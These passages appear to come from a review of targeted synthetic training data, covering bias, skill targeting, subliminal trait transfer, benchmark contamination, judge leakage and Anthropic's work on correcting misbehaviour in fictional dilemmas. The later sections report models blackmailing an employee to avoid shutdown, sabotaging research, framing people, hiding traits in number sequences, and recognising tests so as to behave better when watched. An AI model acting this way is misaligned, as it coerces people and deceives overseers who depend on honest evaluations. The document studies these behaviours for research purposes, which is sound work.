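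The results are noisy for individual professions. For fashion models, the gap favoured women by 19 points after one round and men by 24 after five. In the third row of the table, the overall gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back as the model got worse at the task in general. The study used only one very small model. Still, a developer who uses a model to write about nurses should measure the gap between men and women directly, in the generator and in the model trained on its text. The usual scores may not show it.

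### Generating for current weaknesses

Gaps between other abilities can widen in the same way, because a model that writes its own questions tends to write the kind it can already answer. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its skills in school mathematics. Some skills that were already strong improved, such as answering questions about money, while weak ones such as algebra got weaker.

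Their method, KITE, directs the generator to the weak skills. In each round it has four steps:

1. A language model labels the training questions with the skills they require. From the model's right and wrong answers, a program estimates which skills it has mastered, assuming it answers correctly 90 percent of the time if it has all the necessary skills and 10 percent otherwise.
2. The model writes 2,000 new questions about its weak skills. KITE raises the probability of less likely words to make the questions more varied.
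3. The model answers each question ten times. KITE discards the questions where the answers agree most or least, and keeps 500 from the middle range.
4. GPT-5-mini verifies the answers, and the base model trains from the start on all the human and synthetic data collected so far.

Luo and colleagues compared KITE with other methods after five rounds, using five small models and four reasoning benchmarks. KITE had the highest average for every model, but it beat training on the human data alone by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. Two ordinary ways of generating questions did worse than training on the human data alone for all five models. Because every method kept the human data, none collapsed badly. Over nine rounds with one model, KITE's scores kept rising, but more and more slowly.

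Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 45.2 with KITE. Without the step that identifies weak skills, the average fell to 43.2, the largest drop from removing any part of the method. This is fairly good evidence that targeting weak skills helps, since the number of new questions stayed the same. The comparison with human data is weaker evidence because the model trained on human data got no extra examples. Luo and colleagues didn't measure the individual skills again after KITE, so the higher averages don't show that performance on algebra recovered.

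A model can therefore generate useful questions for itself if something outside it checks the answers. KITE used a stronger model to check them, so some of its gains may come from that model's knowledge, although the competing methods used the same checker.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A generator can even pass on a trait that doesn't seem to appear in its text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train another copy of the same model on the remaining replies. When they ask this copy for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

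Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when the two models came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They attribute this to the two copies starting with the same parameters, so that a change that makes one copy imitate the other's numbers also tends to make the rest of its behaviour more like the other's.

Models can also pass on more serious traits this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a generator to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A second copy of the model learned from the generator's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. It then answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. The copy learned from the probabilities the generator gave to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text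 alone.

Later research suggests that a shared base model makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on number sequences and counted a run as a clear case of transfer if the animal's probability was higher than in every control. With the same base model, 97 percent of runs met this test, and the probability in those runs typically rose by 35 percentage points. Between two different model families, 14 percent met it, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. But when the models learned from the generator's probabilities, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences didn't transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

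Transfer also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the kind of small add-on that Liu and colleagues used to teach facts separately. Feng and colleagues trained a model on numbers from a generator with a preference for cats. The model named the cat 87 percent of the time with the smallest add-on and 3 percent of the time when they trained all its parameters. But training all the parameters also transferred the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA too.

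Developers worried about a trait in a generator should therefore choose one with a different base model and train on its text, not its probabilities. This isn't complete protection, because ordinary sentences can carry a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues had generators with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answer ordinary instructions. Rules and an LLM judge removed the answers that seemed to reveal the preference, but it still passed to other models. People who later read the remaining answers could often find traces of it.

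Developers sometimes have to generate data with a relative of the model they are training. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment on counting letters suggests a way to check for hidden transfer. They trained one copy of a model on a skilled generator's answers to unrelated instructions and another on the ordinary model's answers to the same instructions. The first copy counted letters with 44.1 percent accuracy and the second with 26.6 percent. A developer could run the same comparison for bias or hallucination.

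## How training data come to fit the test

Developers usually judge targeted data by a test score, but the score can improve much more than the behavior the data were meant to correct. The simplest reason is that the test questions are in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in Olmo 3, whose developers published its training data. Its reinforcement learning data included exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the developers had reported the model's score. That score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during the reinforcement learning stage, and the researchers think the copies are the likely reason. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

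Copies of a test in the training data raise a model's score more when the model sees them more often. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models did about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million parameters. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so even ten copies might raise a commercial model's score.

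### Reworded questions

Most developers remove copies by searching for runs of words that a training text shares with a test question. The filter for GPT-3, for example, looked for runs of 13 words. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that such a filter would miss. A test might contain the task "Given a list of integers, return the maximum element", and the training data "Write a function that finds the largest number in an array". The same program solves both tasks, but the sentences have no two consecutive words in common.

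Searching for shorter runs of matching words would catch more reworded test items but also flag more innocent text. Word matching already flags many doubtful cases. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports possible matches for 20.77 percent of a hard maths test, but does not count them all as contamination without a closer look.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "soft contamination" for training a model on items that match test items in content but not in wording. A developer can do this to cheat. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) points out that it can also happen by accident, when a generator writes examples that closely mirror a benchmark. Developers of targeted data run this risk whenever they ask a generator for more questions like the ones a model failed.

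To measure how common soft contamination is, Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For every problem in two programming tests, MBPP and CodeForces, they took the 100 closest matches from each of five training datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each match was the same task, a broader one that included it, or one that supplied the key insight, and Gemini 3 Pro to review the pairs Flash accepted. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems.

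The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates that they had labelled by hand. But the judge also accepted as duplicates up to 5.5 percent of the pairs they had labelled as different. With several hundred candidates per problem, that error rate would produce a false match for nearly every problem, so the figures depend heavily on the second review. The MBPP result is more reliable, since a duplicate was the single closest match for about 90 percent of its problems, compared with 28 percent for CodeForces. It is also less surprising, because MBPP consists of beginners' exercises, such as flattening a nested list, and any large collection of code will include most of them.

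Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters from several model releases, and some other standard filters, on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent. All of them together removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

#### The effect on scores

The researchers then split three tests in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of the questions in one half, and tested it on both halves. One test was MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from trees of facts. To duplicate a mystery, they had a model write a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing details that don't affect the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for the training examples. For each test, they also tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether it had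 learned something more general.

| Training data | Score before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories with changed details | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
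| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the score rose by 22 points even on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training data. The model can't have memorised those answers, so it must have learned something that MuSR's mysteries have in common. Similarity of topic doesn't explain the gain, because training on the non-duplicate texts closest to MuSR barely changed the score. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

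The other tests fit this description less well. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and a version that also shuffled the clues and changed their subject lowered the score to about 28 percent. Reworded MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, the related benchmark, by nearly 12 points, which looks like real progress in programming. Even the MuSR result is open to doubt. Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on the related benchmark, TrueDetective, so a model could get better at mysteries in general and still fail there. Part of the MuSR gain also came from the quality of the reasoning in the examples. The model reached about 82 percent when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning.

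These experiments used nothing but duplicates, so the researchers also tried a more realistic dose. About 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of matches for an MBPP problem were duplicates, which comes to 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They took 10,000 ordinary SFT examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than models trained only on ordinary examples:

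| Model | Ordinary examples | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

The number of duplicates is realistic for a single question, but together they made up 5 percent of the training data, which is a lot for one test. The Olmo result is also weaker than it looks. There was no difference after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse. But 5 percent is not unusual for targeted data, and HypoTermInstruct's share was more than twice that. If targeted examples resemble the test as closely as the new mysteries resembled MuSR, a ten-point gain is weak evidence that training corrected the underlying failure.

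### Detecting contamination

Newer detectors compare meaning as well as words. Di and colleagues have a language model rewrite every task in a standard format, use embeddings to discard pairs that are clearly unrelated, and ask GPT-5 to compare the rest. They tested the method on 540 pairs they had labelled by hand. Its F1 score, which combines the share of duplicates found with the share of flagged pairs that were duplicates, was 0.92 out of 1. Three older methods scored between 0.29 and 0.65, and embedding similarity alone scored 0.58. The embeddings mainly save money, reducing the cost of GPT-5's comparisons from $1,636 to $129.

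Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as contamination. Di and colleagues include pairs of tasks that have different goals but share a central method, though others might consider such pairs ordinary practice. They exclude trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, while Spiesberger and colleagues do not. The two studies would therefore report different amounts of contamination in the same data.

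*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar filter, which Nvidia used for its latest open models. The filter uses shared words and embeddings to shortlist training examples that resemble benchmark questions, and an LLM judge then compares each example with the question it resembles. The developers tested the filter by planting altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. It caught 87.5 percent of those from a test of command-line tasks and 79.1 percent of those from a science exam, with only one false alarm. That is much better than word matching, but the filter still missed about a fifth of the altered science questions. In the real post-training data, it removed 20,671 examples, or 0.09 percent of the total, which matched 6 percent of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

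Overlap between training data and a test is harder to detect when the resemblance is looser. Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, tested word matching on synthetic data and got an F1 score of 0.925 for exact copies, 0.40 for paraphrases and 0.165 for new items about the same concepts. Mehta's own method reached 0.755 on the new items. These numbers are rough because the study is small and its tables give inconsistent results for the best older method.

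Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to look for traces of the test in the model. One method checks whether the model assigns a benchmark a higher probability in its published order than in a shuffled one. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that this method gives statistically valid results but can't detect paraphrases or items that entered the data one at a time. Other methods look for unusually confident outputs, but *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) warns that this signal may become much less informative at the scale of pretraining.

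*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents CoDeC, a method that puts a few items from a benchmark in the prompt and measures whether they help the model predict another item. If the model has already trained on the benchmark, the added items should give it no new information. CoDeC's score also changes when a model has trained on related synthetic data, which makes the method promising for checking targeted data. But the score doesn't show whether the model learned the skill or only patterns specific to the benchmark.

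### Tests that follow the training recipe

Suppose developers generate 5,000 questions about obscure birthdays, train on 4,500 and keep the other 500 for the test. No test question has a duplicate in the training data, so a perfect duplicate filter would remove nothing. But the same generator wrote both sets from the same instructions, and the model can do well by learning whatever those instructions produce. This is a same-recipe test. The MuSR gains on mysteries without duplicates came from this kind of test, as did Gemma's large gain on HypoTermInstruct's invented terms, which hardly carried over to biographies. The next section describes an Anthropic experiment on training data that resembled a test.

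The most widely used example involves IFEval, a 2023 test of how well models follow instructions about the form of a response. Its 541 prompts use only 25 types of constraint, such as including a certain word at least three times, and a program can check each one. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that developers most often improve this skill with targeted synthetic data. Nvidia's developers made such data for Nemotron-4 340B by adding IFEval's own types of constraint to synthetic instructions.

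Pyatkin and colleagues wrote a test, IFBench, with 58 types of constraint that are not in IFEval. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Many leading models scored over 80 percent on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench. The researchers conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints. However, they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, so some of the gap would exist even for a model never trained on IFEval's types.

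Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's constraints but with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences where IFEval used 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range. In another, they compared RL with DPO on the same prompts. RL beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 to 3.4 points on IFBench. A developer who chose between the methods by IFEval alone would greatly overestimate the difference.

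When Pyatkin and colleagues added 29 new types of training constraint and combined several in each prompt, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. So training on varied constraints can teach a skill that carries over to new ones. But they divided a single list to get both the new training constraints and those in IFBench, so IFBench is a less independent test of this model than of others.

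The model also got worse at answering the request itself. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge rates general responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When one prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required certain words in the answer, a model trained this way just repeated the words. Adding a reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30. Much of the gain on IFBench had therefore depended on the model prioritizing the constraint over the request.

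IFBench covers only part of what users ask for. *LIFT* (2026), a later benchmark, adds constraints on what a response must contain and constraints that apply to only part of the response. Like IFBench, it comes with its own training data, so developers can end up fitting the new test as they did the old one.

### Choosing the best of many mixes

Even if the training data have nothing in common with the test, developers can fit the test by using it to choose between models. They might try 20 mixtures of refusals and ordinary examples, test each resulting model on the same 200 questions, and keep the best. Suppose all 20 models would answer 70 percent of such questions correctly in the long run. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

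√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best mix therefore appears to score about 76 percent, a gain of 6 points, although it is no better than the others. With 100 mixes the illusory gain would be about 8 points. A larger test reduces it, and with 1,000 questions the best of 20 would look only 2.7 points better.

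The errors aren't really independent, because all the models answer the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, every score goes up and the ranking stays the same. Only the questions on which the models differ can favour one mix over another. Suppose every model gets 120 of the questions right and another 40 wrong, and each has an even chance on the remaining 40. The average is still 70 percent, but the scores now vary by only

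√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 200 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points, and the best of 20 looks about 3 points better instead of 6.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers were so alike that developers could reuse a test more often before its scores became misleading. Models trained on slightly different mixes of the same data are probably alike too. But similarity doesn't remove the problem. Developers also choose between training settings and saved versions of each model, so there can be far more than 20 candidates.

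Shared questions also make it easier to tell whether two mixes really differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages. In the example above, the standard error of the difference between two models falls from 4.6 points with independent errors to 2.2. Developers who compare many mixes also have to allow for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 exam questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need to account for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

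The reported standard errors may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical test procedures understate standard errors by 40 to 60 percent. If that applied here, the true standard error would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported, and chance could explain larger gains.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) advises the usual remedy, which is to choose the mix on one set of questions and report its score on another. On 200 fresh questions, the winning mix's expected score is 70 percent again. But fresh questions from the same generator remove only the effect of luck, so a mix that won because it taught the model the generator's phrasing would win again.

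Selection can also make contamination worse. Data mixes that contain reworded test questions are more likely to be selected. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns that developers can end up with a worse model this way, because they use the same benchmarks to decide which version to keep.

### A judge related to the generator

Many prompts have no single right answer, so developers have an LLM judge grade the responses. If the judge also wrote the training examples, it may favour a model that has learned to write as it does. To measure this effect, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Preference Leakage*) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other on two sets of open-ended questions.

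For each copy, the researchers calculated

(share of wins from its own generator − average share from both judges) / average share from both judges

and averaged this over the two copies in a pair. For example, if a copy wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own generator judges and 40 percent when the other one does, the result is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 percent.

Leakage was strong only when Gemini was one of the judges. The leakage score was 23.6 percent between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4 percent between LLaMA and Gemini, but −0.1 percent between GPT-4o and LLaMA. Copies of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, showed much the same pattern. A score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and LLaMA were fair, though, because the measure depends on disagreement between the judges. If both favored the same style and overrated both copies, the score would still be near zero.

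The researchers varied how closely the generator and judge were related, and how the model learned from the generator:

| GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge are the same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but DPO instead of SFT | 5.2% |
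| Same model, but only examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

DPO probably causes less leakage than SFT because the generator only chose between existing responses in that experiment, while in SFT the model imitated the generator's writing. Mixing in other data reduced the leakage proportionally, with no safe threshold. The leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

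The judges couldn't reliably recognise responses from models trained on their data, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help. But a small classifier was 82.4 percent accurate at identifying which generator's data a model had been trained on, so the responses did contain detectable differences. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and a newer Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing the formatting had a similar effect.

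For targeted data, a refusal could therefore score well because it sounds like the judge's own refusals. The risk is greatest for responses like college advice, where the judge's preferences are most of the evidence. Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but the result for GPT-4o and LLaMA suggests that two unrelated judges may share preferences, so people should check some of the grades.

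### When practising for the test is legitimate

One could object that most of this is learning rather than contamination. People who practise parking before a driving test become better at parking. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* similarly distinguishes training on a related skill from training on the test's own questions. If a company wants a model to answer customers' questions about a television manual, and its test is a random sample of those questions, then it should train the model on questions as similar to them as possible. A higher score on new questions from the same customers means the model does the job better, even if it has learned nothing about other manuals.

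Spiesberger and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that developers might sensibly try to include every common task in the training data, and that models may be useful even if most of their generalisation is shallow. But they ask developers to say so openly, and they doubt that covering the known tasks can fully replace the ability to handle new ones.

The objection holds when the test is a sample of the task. MuSR is a poor sample of detective work, and IFEval's 25 constraints were chosen because a program can check them, not because users ask for them most often. Hallucination tests are rarely samples either, since users seldom ask about invented terms. Even a good sample goes out of date, for instance when the company releases a new television and customers start asking about features the old manual doesn't cover.

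When developers want to know which of two models is better at learning a task, a comparison is misleading if one model has already had more training on it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, which gives every model the same additional training before comparing them. If a new data mix won only because it made the model familiar with the test's format, its advantage should shrink once the other models have had that training too. The method needs suitable training data, and for reasoning tasks the results can change substantially with the choice of training set. It also doesn't measure how well a model will perform for users, who get it without the extra training.

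## A case in which training data resembled the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's comparison of training data that resembled a test with data that did not. Anthropic was trying to correct harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, not hallucination or bias, but it also used targeted synthetic data and had the same problem of telling whether training had fixed the behavior or only raised the test score.

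In the best-known dilemma, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4. Two other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

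### The suspected cause

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model never had to use tools, such as an email account. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training leaves a gap like this, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

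They also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, but rejected this because the failure rate fell during further reinforcement learning. However, that experiment used only environments that target harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about training for coding and other skills.

A separate experiment supports the idea of a gap. The researchers took RL environments in which a user makes a harmful request and added more varied system prompts and tool descriptions, leaving the request unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request. Mixing in these environments made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the honeypots. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so either could be responsible.

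### Training on scenarios like the test

To reduce these failures, the researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the scenarios, and an LLM judge removed the responses in which it acted unethically. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the average failure rate on the three honeypots only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well.

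They then changed how they generated the responses, using a system prompt that told the model, for example, to be honest and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. The best version reduced the failure rate to about 3 percent, and a training set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1 percent.

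The model behaves well in both kinds of transcript. In one from the first set, an AI that assesses damaged boats considers sabotaging a competitor and rejects the idea in a single sentence, because it would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. In one from the second set, an AI considers falsifying performance data and spends longer on the ethics, explaining that this would be deceptive and admitting that the comparison it faces is unfair, before deciding to object openly. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an example matter more than the action.

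### Training on advice

The next dataset moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a threshold, suggests letting the defences do more without approval when their actions are easy to reverse, and recommends involving the people who run the grid.

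The pipeline for writing this "difficult advice" has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* (2026) is the document that sets out the company's intentions for the model's values and behaviour.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude revise the draft, for example to make it sound more like a real person.
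5. Generate a response, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Give Claude the whole exchange and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section better.

About 3 million tokens of this advice did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average failure rate |
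|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19% |

The last row shows that being unlike the test was not enough to make the data work. Training on the advice without its final rewrite barely improved on the original model, although that advice was just as different from the test as the rewritten version. The quality of the responses made a much larger difference, as it had with the test-like scenarios.

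The two kinds of data also had different effects outside the honeypots. Anthropic reports that training on test-like scenarios did not improve performance on its automated alignment assessment, which tests for many kinds of misbehaviour across a wide range of situations. On an older version of the assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either the 30-million-token or the 85-million-token set.

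### Documents and stories

The researchers also tried changing what the model had learned about AIs before it became an assistant. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained a base model on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining data, then on a small, general set of chats so it could hold a conversation. In a first experiment, 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced the failure rate on the honeypots. The stories were not about blackmail or situations like those in the honeypots.

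A larger collection was about the constitution itself. To keep it varied, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote documents of each subtype. Its instructions were to include a range of opinions, including critical ones, and not to invent facts about the outside world. A new copy of Claude revised every draft, and a final filter removed documents that did not fit the constitution.

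With a large set of these documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and the experiment started from a base model with little safety training. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. In separate comparisons, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI staying calm or setting boundaries in an ordinary difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

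Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from chats. When the researchers turned the same material into questions and answers, models trained on it recalled the constitution less well and hallucinated more about it. The researchers suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat containing unfamiliar facts may also teach it that an assistant makes things up. Gekhman and colleagues described much the same danger in fine-tuning on new knowledge.

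A model could also learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they learned more than the words. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

The benefits of the documents also persisted through RL, which comes later in training and could have undone them. The researchers gave four versions of a smaller model the same harmlessness training, and those that started out better behaved kept their lead.

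### How a low score can hide the failure

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can make misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Suppose a model blackmails people in the email test and also falsifies records in situations that nobody has tested. Developers can at least see from the blackmail that something is wrong. If they train on similar emails until the blackmail stops, they lose that warning, while the model may go on falsifying records.

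The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the scenarios that resembled the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the choice of data was responsible. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on this test and still misbehave considerably more than other models elsewhere.

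Readers also cannot tell from the blackmail rate alone which of the two methods produced a model. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test, but the later models were not, at least up to May 2026.

Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular trick for getting around a model's safety rules. They object to it here because they see blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure.

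### What the comparison leaves open

The advice and the test-like scenarios differ in more than their resemblance to the test. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, the model does not have to act, and Claude rewrote the responses using the constitution. The test-like responses were generated from shorter instructions about honesty and rules, without that rewrite. The advice data's better result on the broad assessment could therefore come from the rewriting rather than from its being less similar to the honeypots.

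The researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting the test-like responses in the same way, using the same number of tokens for both sets, and running the broad assessment again. If the advice still did better, its difference from the test would be a more convincing explanation. The existing experiments show that high-quality responses help a great deal and that data can improve the honeypot score without resembling the honeypots.

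The researchers also tried many datasets and compared them on the same honeypots, which can make the best-scoring dataset look better than it is. The same can happen when developers choose among mixtures of data. Luck is unlikely to explain a fall from 22 to about 1 percent, but differences of a point or two mean little. The result on the broad assessment is useful partly because it comes from a different test.

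That test is still Anthropic's own. The company wrote the constitution, which is a choice about how a model should behave. It also generated the data, trained the models and designed the assessments. In its 2026 audits, Claude models act as both investigator and judge, so the judge may share blind spots with the model that generated the training data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work differently for other developers. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they have no systematic evidence on how the effects change with model size.

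### Could the model have recognised the test?

A model might also score well because it can recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic finished pretraining the models in the main experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have been trained on accounts of it. Later models, such as Claude Opus 5, which has knowledge up to May 2026, could have been. But even without such training, a model could recognize the test because a story about an affair and an imminent shutdown looks contrived.

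There is direct evidence that Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, emails designed to provoke blackmail activated features that seemed to represent artificial or suspicious situations. When researchers suppressed these features, the model's outputs mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Recognizing tests therefore accounts for some of its improvement, but probably not all.

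Training on thousands of honeypots is an obvious possible cause, since it could teach a model what a honeypot looks like. But it can't be the only cause, because later Claude models recognise tests too. A talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, argues that developers should expect this by default when they train modern models with RL. Another talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes a similar problem at OpenAI. Deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written rules, reduced scheming thirtyfold in two OpenAI models, but the models also became more aware of their situation during the training.

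For its June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used three methods to measure how often the model recognised that it was being tested. It searched the model's internal state for signs of recognition, translated that state into words, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the situation had been a test. All three methods showed high rates of recognition, though often for different situations. The rates were lowest for scenarios based on real coding sessions at the company.

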